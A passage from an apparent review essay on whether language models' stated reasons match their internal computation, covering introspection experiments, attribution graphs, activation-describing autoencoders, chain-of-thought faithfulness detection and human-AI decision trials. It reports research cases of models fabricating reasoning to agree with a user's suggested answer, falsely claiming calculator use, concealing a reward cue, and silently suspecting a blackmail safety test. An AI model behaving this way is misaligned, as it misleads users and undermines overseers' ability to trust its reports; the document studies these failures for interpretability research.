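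Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it might have worked out the concept from its own text. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same patterns did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agreeable.

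The model still failed much more often than it succeeded. In one trial with "ocean" injected, it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed. He warns that even a correct report may contain invented details, such as a claim that the concept felt intrusive.

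Another of his experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the reply, it tended to accept the word as its own. So the model's account of what it had meant depended partly on its earlier activations, which aren't in the text. The experiment also shows that anyone who can alter those activations can give the model a false memory of this kind.

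Other researchers have since found similar effects in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), partly by Anthropic researchers and so not fully independent, tested Google's Gemma 3 27B. At one injection strength, the model detected 10.8% of injections and correctly named 4.6%, with no false alarms. Removing a pattern in its activations that leads it to refuse requests raised detection to 63.8%, but the model also reported an injection in 7.3% of trials without one. The researchers suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts, and that this hides some of what they can detect. Before its training as an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

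Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an injection makes a model's state unusual, so the model could succeed by noticing something odd without knowing that anyone had changed its activations. To test this, they added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept but nobody injected anything. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when they could answer that the prompt was responsible, they couldn't reliably tell prompting from injection. According to Singh and colleagues, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that models can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the concept.

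Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states as its own, the way a person can think "I was guessing". They accept that injection tests a model's access to something outside the input. The owner can be less demanding, because an accurate report would help her however the model produced it. But detecting a planted concept one time in five falls far short of showing that a model can report why it recommended a lease.

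### Predicting a decision and explaining it

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. The paper is about models that account for people's decisions, but the distinction also applies to models' accounts of their own. An explanation that improves predictions may cite the right details and still be wrong about why they matter.

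Suppose a model favours shops with low rent and explains that low rent leaves a margin for bad months. The explanation helps an observer correctly predict that the model will favour the next shop with low rent. But the model may favour such shops only because the reviews it learned from did. In that case, if the owner says she has savings to cover any bad month, the stated reason loses most of its force but the recommendation stays the same. A test that varied only the rent would not reveal this. Mayne and colleagues mostly varied the details recorded in their datasets, so their gains show that explanations help predict the effect of those details, but show little about whether the model acts on the reasons it gives.

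The objection also applies to people, since any way of thinking that led to the same choices would give the same fitted weights. The questions about short cuts examine more closely how people decided, and fewer than half of the deciders got them completely right. Still, prediction is much of what a user wants from an explanation. If the owner's next questions resemble the ones in the test, an explanation that predicts the answers is useful to her even if the reason behind it is wrong.

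The human and model results are on different scales:

| Decider | Own account | Outsider's account | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes | 0.80 | about 0.63 | correlation with fitted weights |
| People choosing films | 0.57 | about 0.32 | correlation with fitted weights |
| GPT-5 models | 35.9% | 31.7% | gain in prediction |
| Claude 4.5 models | 30.2% | 28.0% | gain in prediction |
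| Gemma 3 models | 35.0% | 33.2% | gain in prediction |

These figures can't be used to calculate how many times better people know themselves than models do, because the human and model observers also had different tasks. The human observers studied all of one person's choices and tried to describe that person, while the outside models only explained why they had given the same answer to one question. People therefore did clearly better than well-informed observers, whereas models did only slightly better than poorly informed ones. A model that had studied 100 of GPT-5.2's answers might explain GPT-5.2 better than it explains itself.

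Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models' correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 with the human figure of 0.80. But the human figure is an average of separate correlations, each over one person's nine attributes, while each model figure is a single correlation over hundreds of attributes from many kinds of choice. Unlike the people, the models had also been trained to report accurately.

### A change that nobody could guess

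To settle the question, an experimenter would have to change what a decider cares about in a way the decider could not infer. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues, which can change how much weight people give to an attribute. If participants reported the change accurately, their general beliefs about themselves could hardly explain that accuracy.

With a model, the experimenter could alter the activations so that the model gives street noise more weight when it chooses between shops. Suppose its choices show that this weight has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. With the alteration still in place, she would then ask the model how much weight it gives each factor, without showing it its choices. A nearly identical model without the alteration would read all the choices and estimate those weights too. In further runs, the prompt would mention street noise without affecting the choices,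 to check that the model isn't just reporting whatever is salient.

If the model reported about 0.5 after the alteration and about 0.1 when the prompt only mentioned noise, and came closer to the actual weight than its twin in both cases, it would have introspective access to that weight. If it reported 0.5 in both cases, it would be reporting that noise had come up, whether or not noise had affected its choices. If it reported 0.1 in both cases, the owner would learn more about its advice by showing its past choices to another model than by asking it.

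## Whether a model's internal activity bears out its rationale

Someone with access to a model's activations can compare them with its rationale. Probes for early answers already do this, but only for one piece of information that the experimenter picks in advance. To tell whether a rationale names the steps the model actually took, researchers need tools that can also reveal steps they didn't think to look for.

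### Tracing a sum

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024.

A single neuron in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be unreadable. The researchers therefore train a replacement model, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. This model imitates parts of the network but builds its results from 30 million features. A feature is inactive most of the time and often stands for something a person can recognise, such as Texas. The researchers name features by reading the texts that activate them.

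They then run a prompt through the replacement, calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output, discard the weak links, and group features with related meanings by hand. The replacement never matches the original exactly, so the graph also contains "error nodes", which make up the difference and which nobody can interpret.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude, which the researchers test by changing Claude's own activations. In the graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut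 alongside the two-step route.

For 36 + 59, the graph again shows two routes. One roughly estimates that something near 36 plus something near 60 is near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

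This account is partly right, because the graph contains a step for 6 + 9. However, the tens come from the estimate rather than from carrying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them by a different process. The model gave the explanation that anyone would give, which resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

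Claude also uses the last-digit rule outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal, it predicts 1995 as the year of publication, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the researchers labeled this step correctly.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

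The school method does give the right sum. It is more worrying when the model chooses its steps to reach the answer a user wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. Claude can't calculate this cosine directly. When the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and agreed that the answer was 4.

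Claude's written reasoning gets the 4 from the 0.8, but the graph shows it working backward, with features for the suggested answer of 4 and for dividing by 5 combining to produce the 0.8. Suppressing those features in the real model moved its output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude wrote a chain of thought that ended at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph shows Claude actually taking the square root of 64, and no suggestion changed its final answer.

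When it was given no suggested answer, Claude claimed to have found the cosine with a calculator, which it did not have. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing. This conclusion is weaker than the one about working backwards, because the graph leaves out much of the computation and the missing part may include a calculation.

### A diagnosis that the graph supports

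Graphs can also confirm a rationale. The researchers described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph shows that features for preeclampsia became active before the word had appeared, mainly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that Claude had also represented.

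The evidence was less clear in another case, in which Claude chose to ask about chest pain in a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles. Its rationale was that chest pain would point to something more acute and possibly life-threatening than heart failure. The graph contains features for both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, which fits this rationale, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had weighed one against the other or whether the danger to life had influenced its choice of question.

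These are the successful cases. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also had a good idea of what to look for; in the cosine problem, for example, they had supplied the suggested answer themselves.

The replacement model also copies the original's attention, the part of a network that moves information between tokens, without explaining it. The graph therefore shows what Claude did with the suggested answer but not why Claude used it. If the model recommends that the shop owner sign the lease, a graph might show a path from "dream come true" to "sign" but not what made the model treat her hopes as a reason.

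### Turning activations into sentences

Drawing and interpreting a graph for each prompt takes a lot of work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train a model to describe activations in English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make this estimate more accurate.

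The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one, h̄ the average activation and E an average over many texts. Rebuilding every activation perfectly would score 1, and returning the average every time would score 0. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require a description to be readable or true. The descriptions are readable because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each text. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from that starting point. Some of what sounds like a report of the model's thoughts may therefore be an imitation of those summaries.

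The descriptions have nevertheless led to findings that other methods support. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run code for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had gone back to that figure. An attribution graph also showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's result.

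Researchers can also edit a description, rebuild activations from the old and new versions, and add the difference to the model's activations. In another experiment, a system prompt promised Claude a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, and the edit worked better than a random change. This is causal evidence that the activations contained information about the reward that was missing from the answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and the researchers could not easily reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

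A similar edit, replacing a rabbit with a mouse, changed the rhyme Claude was planning for a couplet only about half the time. Some of the altered lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The descriptions also contain invented details. Those for the couplet quoted an earlier line that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general subject of a text were true more often than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes. They could measure errors only in claims about the input text, because those can be checked. A user would want to know what the model was thinking, but nobody knows how often the verbaliser is wrong about that.

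### How a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training cannot fill this gap. A description may both identify an activation and explain what it does, but the reconstructor needs only the identification. They imagine a description that first says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be true, false or missing without affecting the score. Even if the second part helps, it raises the score by bringing the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

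Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments and rely mainly on reinterpreting a test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, deleting false but related claims harmed it less, and deleting false, unrelated claims harmed it least. Šekrst and Geld argue that if the score depended on truth alone, deleting either kind of false claim should have the same effect. The result fits their view that the score rewards closeness, though both closeness and truth could affect it. A direct test would compare the scores of a true and a false account of an activation whose role experimenters had already established, such as the one for Texas.

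They also question what an edit proves, because changing "reward" to "penalty" may work like adding a new instruction to the prompt. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it is a belief about what the model will gain.

The objection matters most where there is nothing to check a description against. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer but didn't, and it never said it suspected the scenario. The description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". For 10 of 16 sets of test questions, descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10 sets, it never voiced the suspicion. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it changed in the expected direction when they altered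 activations associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But an activation that responded only to the formatting of exam questions could produce the same pattern.

They propose reporting the two parts of a description separately and treating the explanatory part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something close to this in their case studies. The proposal would matter more to someone who receives a page of fluent descriptions and no experiments, since she would judge both the descriptions and the rationale by how convincing they sound.

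### Following words through a chain of thought

Another tool describes activations in single words rather than sentences. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026, and Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use it to look for unfaithful reasoning. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to write, either next or later on. For each layer ℓ, researchers calculate

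J(ℓ) = E[ Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ],

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and L is the last layer. Each fraction gives the effect of a small change in that activation on the last layer at token t′. The sum covers the current token and all later ones, and E is an average over many ordinary texts. The network's usual final step then converts the result into words.

Every word thus gets a direction at every layer, and J-space is the collection of these directions. If an activation points strongly in the direction for "rent", activations like it tend to make the model write "rent" at some point. The lens averages over other texts, so it shows what such an activation usually leads to, which may differ from what it did in this case.

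To build their detector, VERITAS, Wang and colleagues divide each chain of thought into five stretches and average the activations in each stretch at every layer. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful chain, they subtract the unfaithful chain's averages from the faithful chain's and find the words whose directions best match the difference. VERITAS then measures how strongly a new chain's activations point towards those words, at which layers and stretches, and how the pattern changes. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the chain faithful or unfaithful.

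The table gives its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful chains and on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Problems | Source of the labels | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (questions with misleading hints) | hint test | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| Algebra | expert readers | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| Logic | expert readers | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| Common misconceptions | expert readers | 76.8% | 77.3% |
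| Biomedicine | expert readers | 64.1% | 62.1% |

The averages are 74.9% and 73.7%, about 9 points above the best competing method for each model. They may slightly overstate the detector's performance, because Wang and colleagues report results from its best-scoring configuration. Small language models that judged the text alone did little better than chance.

Most of the chains, however, came from models other than the two at the top of the table, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose activations outsiders can't see. The researchers fed each finished chain through Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded those two models' activations as they read it. A model reading another model's chain has only the question and the text, so for those chains VERITAS can't be comparing a rationale with the computation that produced it. Whatever it detects must be in the writing, even if the small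 judges missed it.

The labels add to the difficulty. In BonaFide, the faithful chains are those that acknowledge relying on the hint. The words that best distinguished them included "text", "provided" and "statement", which a chain might well use to mention a hint, so VERITAS may partly be detecting the mention itself. The other problems come from FaithCoT-Bench, where experts agreed closely about which chains were faithful. But they too were reading text, so a detector trained on their verdicts learns what looks unfaithful to an expert.

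Wang and colleagues also sorted the words into four groups by hand. They suggest that faithful reasoning stays tied to the context and includes more checking, while unfaithful reasoning is mostly explanation and reporting. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. They did not test whether altering activations makes a chain more faithful, and they leave that for future work.

### An experiment on the lease

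A fair test of any of these tools would use activations from the model that gave the advice, and labels that don't depend on anyone reading its rationale. An experimenter could collect several hundred requests for advice, each containing a phrase like "dream come true", and run each request many times with and without the phrase to see which recommendations it swayed. One group of analysts would then try to identify those recommendations using the tool, and another group would try using only the model's thinking text and answers.

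Suppose, for the shop, the model recommends signing in 80% of runs with the phrase and 45% without it. The experimenter would leave the phrase in the prompt, suppress the activations that the analysts labelled as representing the owner's enthusiasm, and run the request again. For comparison, she would also suppress an unrelated pattern of the same size in a separate run.

If the first change brought the figure down to about 45% and the second left it near 80%, the label would be right about what those activations do. If the analysts with the tool also identified the swayed recommendations more reliably than the readers did, the owner would have good reason to trust the tool when it contradicted the rationale. But if suppressing the enthusiasm left the figure at 80%, the tool would have shown only that the model had registered her excitement, which she already knew.

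## Whether stating intent, assumptions and reasoning improves joint work

Few people can inspect a model's activations, but anyone can tell a model what they want, write down their assumptions, or read the reasoning it displays. These habits might improve decisions even when the model's rationale is unfaithful. In the mug factory, the list of assumptions revealed the new camera, whether or not the model had relied on the list. But the habits might also take up time and make people more confident without improving their decisions. Trials have to measure decisions to find out, and many measure only what people thought of the software.

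### Asking what the user wants

The shop owner's first message leaves out a lot, including whether she needs the shop to replace her salary or only wants an excuse to leave her job. A model can ask her or guess.

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, trained a model called Nous to ask. Its task is to produce scientific diagrams, which people often find hard to describe. The researchers define a diagram by a list of attributes, such as its layout, its colours and the number of parts. Nous starts with a probability for each value of each attribute, taken from 1,000 diagrams in published papers. Its uncertainty about an attribute V is the Shannon entropy,

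H(V) = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v),

which is measured in bits. The entropy is 0 when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely. Each time the user answers a question, Nous earns the entropy of every attribute that the answer settles.

Suppose diagrams have four equally common layouts and 90% of them use colour. Learning a diagram's layout gives 2 bits of information, while learning whether it uses colour gives about 0.47, so Nous receives over four times as much reward for asking about the layout. The reward is calculated from the probabilities, so it doesn't require human ratings of the questions.

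However, a question that removes more uncertainty can be less important. If the owner is equally likely to paint her shopfront any of eight colours, asking which one gives 3 bits of information. Asking whether she has enough savings to get through a bad year gives 1 bit, if yes and no are equally likely. The value-of-information calculation ranks the savings question higher, because only its answer could change whether she should sign. The difference between uncertainty and importance matters less for a diagram, where every attribute is part of the finished product.

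The reward can also count the same information twice, because it treats the attributes as independent. If half of all diagrams were circular with curved arrows and the other half were square with straight ones, there would be only 1 bit to learn, but Nous could get 1 bit of reward for asking about the layout and another for asking about the arrows. Sun and colleagues defend independence as an approximation that works best early in a conversation, when the large and mostly unrelated choices are still open. Their formula also doesn't account for the user's time.

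They report that Nous led the systems they compared on efficiency and result quality. One of those systems was GPT-5, prompted to ask questions, which is presumably a far larger model. But Nous was trained on conversations with a simulated user, called the Oracle, that held the complete description of a diagram and gave its answers in a fixed format. The people Nous is supposed to help often don't know what they want, and one of them might reply "something cleaner", which doesn't settle any attribute.

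### Guessing what the user wants

Someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. The system in *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) guesses such needs before it looks anything up. It scores the gap between the literal question and the probable need from 0 to 1, and this score caps the number of lookups, from none below 0.2 to five at 0.8 and above. The Lin Wei question scores 0.6, which allows three lookups, but the system stops after two because it has already found that she is busy.

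The researchers tested AURA with 100 questions in a simulated town, and a language model scored how well the answers covered the unstated needs. AURA scored 0.804, a version that looked things up without inferring intent scored 0.733, and literal answers scored 0.223. The version that didn't infer intent therefore achieved most of the improvement over literal answers, and inferring intent added about 0.07. In the main experiments, the same small OpenAI model ran the system and scored the answers.

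Even the 0.07 may have little to do with understanding the user. When Li and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed, one that kept only the limit on lookups beat the complete system, and the model's suggestions about what to look up slightly hurt performance. The gap score also failed a calibration check, with a correlation of −0.33. They conclude that the score is useful for deciding when to look things up, but not for estimating how much the lookups will help.

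This approach works only if the model can look up the missing information. AURA didn't improve results on tests where the information was already in the prompt or where the model couldn't get it. A model could guess that the owner would want to know about roadworks, then check the council's notices. But it would have to ask about her savings and her reasons for wanting a shop, because they aren't in any file it can open.

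### What a question costs

Much less evidence comes from real users, and it consists mostly of remarks by a few people. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a prototype that questions writers about the logic of their drafts. Some feedback suggested that the questions made people think for themselves, but the prototype also asked about points users felt they had already addressed.

In *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) interviewed five professionals who make or recommend business decisions. Some wanted a model to clarify the goal before starting. One said, "Solving the wrong problem faster is still the wrong problem." But when asked how software should comment on the quality of their reasoning, four of the five preferred a concrete recommendation to a question. Perhaps people mind being asked what they want less than being asked whether they have thought hard enough, but five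 interviews are too few to establish that.

There is a middle course, in which the model guesses and shows the user its guess. Suppose that answering a question takes one minute, that a wrong guess costs 20 minutes of rework, and that the model guesses wrong 20% of the time. A silent guess then costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes on average, so asking is better. If the model displays its guess and the user takes 0.2 minutes to read it, the average cost is

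0.2 + (1 − c) × 4 minutes,

where c is the share of wrong guesses she catches. This comes to less than a minute only if she catches more than 80% of them. The students who used LeanSide spotted 83% of the translations that had changed their meaning, but LeanSide made them give a verdict on every step. Someone who glances at a guess and clicks past it will probably catch fewer, and a direct question would then save her time.

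### Writing purposes and assumptions down

Feng, Zhao and Crisan (2026) took this middle course with data analysts in *IntentLint*. Their software works inside a computational notebook, a document of code, results and comments that several analysts may share. When an analyst types a request to an AI assistant, IntentLint infers what she is trying to do and proposes it as a rule, for example that anyone who runs a correlation must name the variables. She can accept, edit or reject the rule. IntentLint then checks the whole team's later requests against the accepted rules and warns of any conflict before the assistant writes code.

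Sixteen analysts spent 20 minutes with IntentLint and 20 with GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, on different tasks and in varied order. In total, they edited their requests 75 times with IntentLint and 40 times with Copilot, and edited code directly 18 times with IntentLint and 33 times with Copilot. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for how well the tool made them think carefully about their reasoning was 5.5 for IntentLint and 4 for Copilot. For catching errors and conflicts early, the medians were 7 and 2. They also found their requests clearer with IntentLint (6 against 3), although the paper prints two different significance levels for this result. They didn't find the work significantly more demanding with either tool.

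Feng and colleagues state that they were not testing whether the analyses got better. Participants may have made the extra edits because they were thinking more clearly, or because the interface kept proposing them, with an average of 22 warnings per session. The large difference in catching conflicts is also unsurprising, since only one of the two tools had a panel for that purpose. Participants worked alone on notebooks that the researchers had prepared, so the study could not show whether the tool reduces misunderstandings between colleagues.

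One participant felt able to say that the generated code looked good from the panels and warnings alone. This is risky because they don't show errors that no rule covers. Where rules existed, the checks were fairly reliable, with an average agreement of 0.86 with human judgements, but they raised some false alarms, such as a conflict between two variables that shared a name but never interacted.

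Chang and colleagues built their system, Criticality, on Paul and Elder's elements of reasoning, much as *Rationalize* proposes. The model drafts a purpose, and the user corrects it before the model goes on to the questions, assumptions and later elements. The model also searches a user-supplied document for passages that support or contradict each claim. Thirteen people made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who didn't know which tool a person had used gave higher marks to the rationales written with Criticality.

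The raters' marks are better evidence than the participants' own opinions, but the raters marked rationales, and a person can write a good rationale for a bad decision. Criticality also writes a summary with a recommendation, its trade-offs and links to the evidence, so the raters may have been partly marking the software's writing. One professional who saw an early version called it "a clear map of how the model is thinking", but it shows only what the model wrote, which may differ from how the model reached its answer.

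Another possible problem is that Criticality switches off any assumption for which it finds too little support in the document, and leaves it out of later steps unless the user switches it back on. In an illustration by Chang and colleagues, a student choosing a career restores an assumption because it concerns his own situation and not the 290-page report he uploaded. At the mug factory, the software could switch off an assumption about the unrecorded camera for lack of a citation, and the analyst might miss the correct explanation unless he or she noticed and restored the assumption.

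The software can also examine the person's argument instead of presenting its own. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people predicted house prices while an AI used counterfactuals to point out possible flaws in their arguments. They over-relied on the AI less often than people given ordinary AI advice. The method took more mental effort and was especially useful to people who already knew AI technology very well. This result measures what people did with the advice, unlike the IntentLint ratings.

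### Trials that checked the answers

Intelligence agencies taught analysts to lay out their reasoning long before chatbots existed, and psychologists have tested whether doing so leads to correct answers. The best-studied technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for an idea one already holds. Analysts list the possible explanations, mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

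Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work on a problem with a known answer, either with or without the technique. The analysts who had learned it didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. Whitesmith (2019) tested the same technique and found no significant reduction in confirmation bias or in the effect of the order of the evidence.

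In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts trained in the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their conclusions than untrained colleagues. A study that measured only the first of these would have reported a success, and the studies of IntentLint and Criticality took only measures of that kind. The researchers afterwards adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaged them across analysts, which cut the error by 61%.

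None of these trials involved AI, and the technique they tested requires scoring evidence in a grid, which the key assumptions check does not. A model could also carry out the steps the analysts skipped. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people reason better when they write their reasoning in a grid.

### Showing people the model's reasoning

The owner could also read the model's reasoning without writing down her assumptions, hoping to notice where it has missed something she knows. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this approach with 752 people playing hiring managers.

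Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula known only to the researchers turned the ratings into a decision to hire or not, with personality counting most. Participants saw ten past decisions to help them work out roughly how the ratings mattered. For each new candidate, they made their own choice, saw a Gemini model's recommendation, and then made a final choice. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer. In the first 20 rounds, neither they nor the model saw the personality rating. In the next 20, only the participants saw it, and the researchers told them so.

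One group saw only the recommendation, another saw one line of reasoning that led to it, and another saw three. The last column shows how much the accuracy of the final choices rose, in percentage points, once participants had the personality rating.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI, first 20 rounds | Agreed with the AI, next 20 rounds | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
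| One line of reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Three lines of reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

All three groups used what they knew, but those who saw the model's reasoning used their own knowledge less. They kept agreeing with the model even though they knew it lacked the most important fact. Shortening the reasoning didn't help, and neither did making participants choose for themselves first.

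The last column somewhat overstates the harm. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning made people modestly more accurate when they knew nothing extra, because the model was better at the task than they were. The groups shown reasoning therefore started higher and had less to gain. Suppose, with invented starting levels, that accuracy rose from 70% to 88.2% without reasoning and from 71% to 86% with three lines of reasoning. The gains would differ by 3.2 points, as in the experiment, but final accuracy would differ by only 2.2.

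Participants also saw a tidied version of the model's reasoning, in which every line led to the same recommendation. Raw reasoning often contains hesitations or changes of direction, and might persuade people less. But most users of commercial models also see a tidied version.

A model can also display its reasoning in a form that is easy to check. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model divide its solutions to school maths problems into self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result. Users can click on a step to see which earlier steps it depends on. If they find a mistake, they can correct that step, and the model redoes everything after it. This comes close to the targeted correction that Dasgupta and colleagues want.

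Eighty people each checked four solutions, two of them wrong. Participants rated the new format easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But those who used it judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those who had the ordinary format. Approving every solution would have scored 50%. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from about 17 points worse to 5 points better with the new format, so a large benefit is unlikely.

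Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format ever recognised a mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 others. When these people dealt with wrong solutions, their feedback led to a correct answer 36% of the time with the new format and 60% with the ordinary one, again not a significant difference. Schröppel suggests that length may be the reason, since the structured solutions were about three times as long. People preferred the new format even though it didn't help them, so their opinions alone would have supported using it.

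### Facts to check and arguments to accept

Intensive care doctors used AI information in more varied ways. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) followed six hospital teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud about the records of real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI found the 100 most similar past patients and used them to report facts such as what was unusual about the present case or how often other doctors had chosen each treatment. It wasn't a language model and wrote no rationale.

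For one patient, every version of the display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered giving diuretics, and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors who had no AI considered them. Mentioning an option seems to have been enough to prompt doctors to consider it, whether or not the AI recommended it.

For another patient, one display flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which would be a reason to give less fluid. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked further, because the notes also recorded a recent heart scan that showed no such disease. They concluded that the old problem had gone and that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI was willing to give her more than a litre. The flag prompted a check that led the four doctors away from what the AI would have suggested.

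The participants in the hiring experiment could only weigh an argument for a conclusion against a rating that the argument didn't mention, whereas the doctors could check a specific fact against a patient's record. This may explain why the argument kept people from using what they knew, while the doctors' display sometimes prompted them to use it. Expertise is another possible explanation, and the numbers are tiny. Sivaraman and colleagues also didn't measure whether the decisions were good, so nobody knows whether the diuretics that nine doctors gave would have helped the patient.

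The doctors saw little use for AI where guidelines already settle the treatment, except as confirmation. They were more interested in it for decisions on which experienced doctors disagree, such as how much fluid to give, and they wanted statistics about similar patients more than recommendations.

### Who gains from working together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked beyond particular displays to whether people and AI do better together. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. This comparison is demanding because a person can improve a great deal with AI and still do worse than the AI alone.

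The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, and combinations of people and AI did significantly better in tasks where people created something. The combination beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Having the AI explain its advice made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used systems much weaker than current language models.

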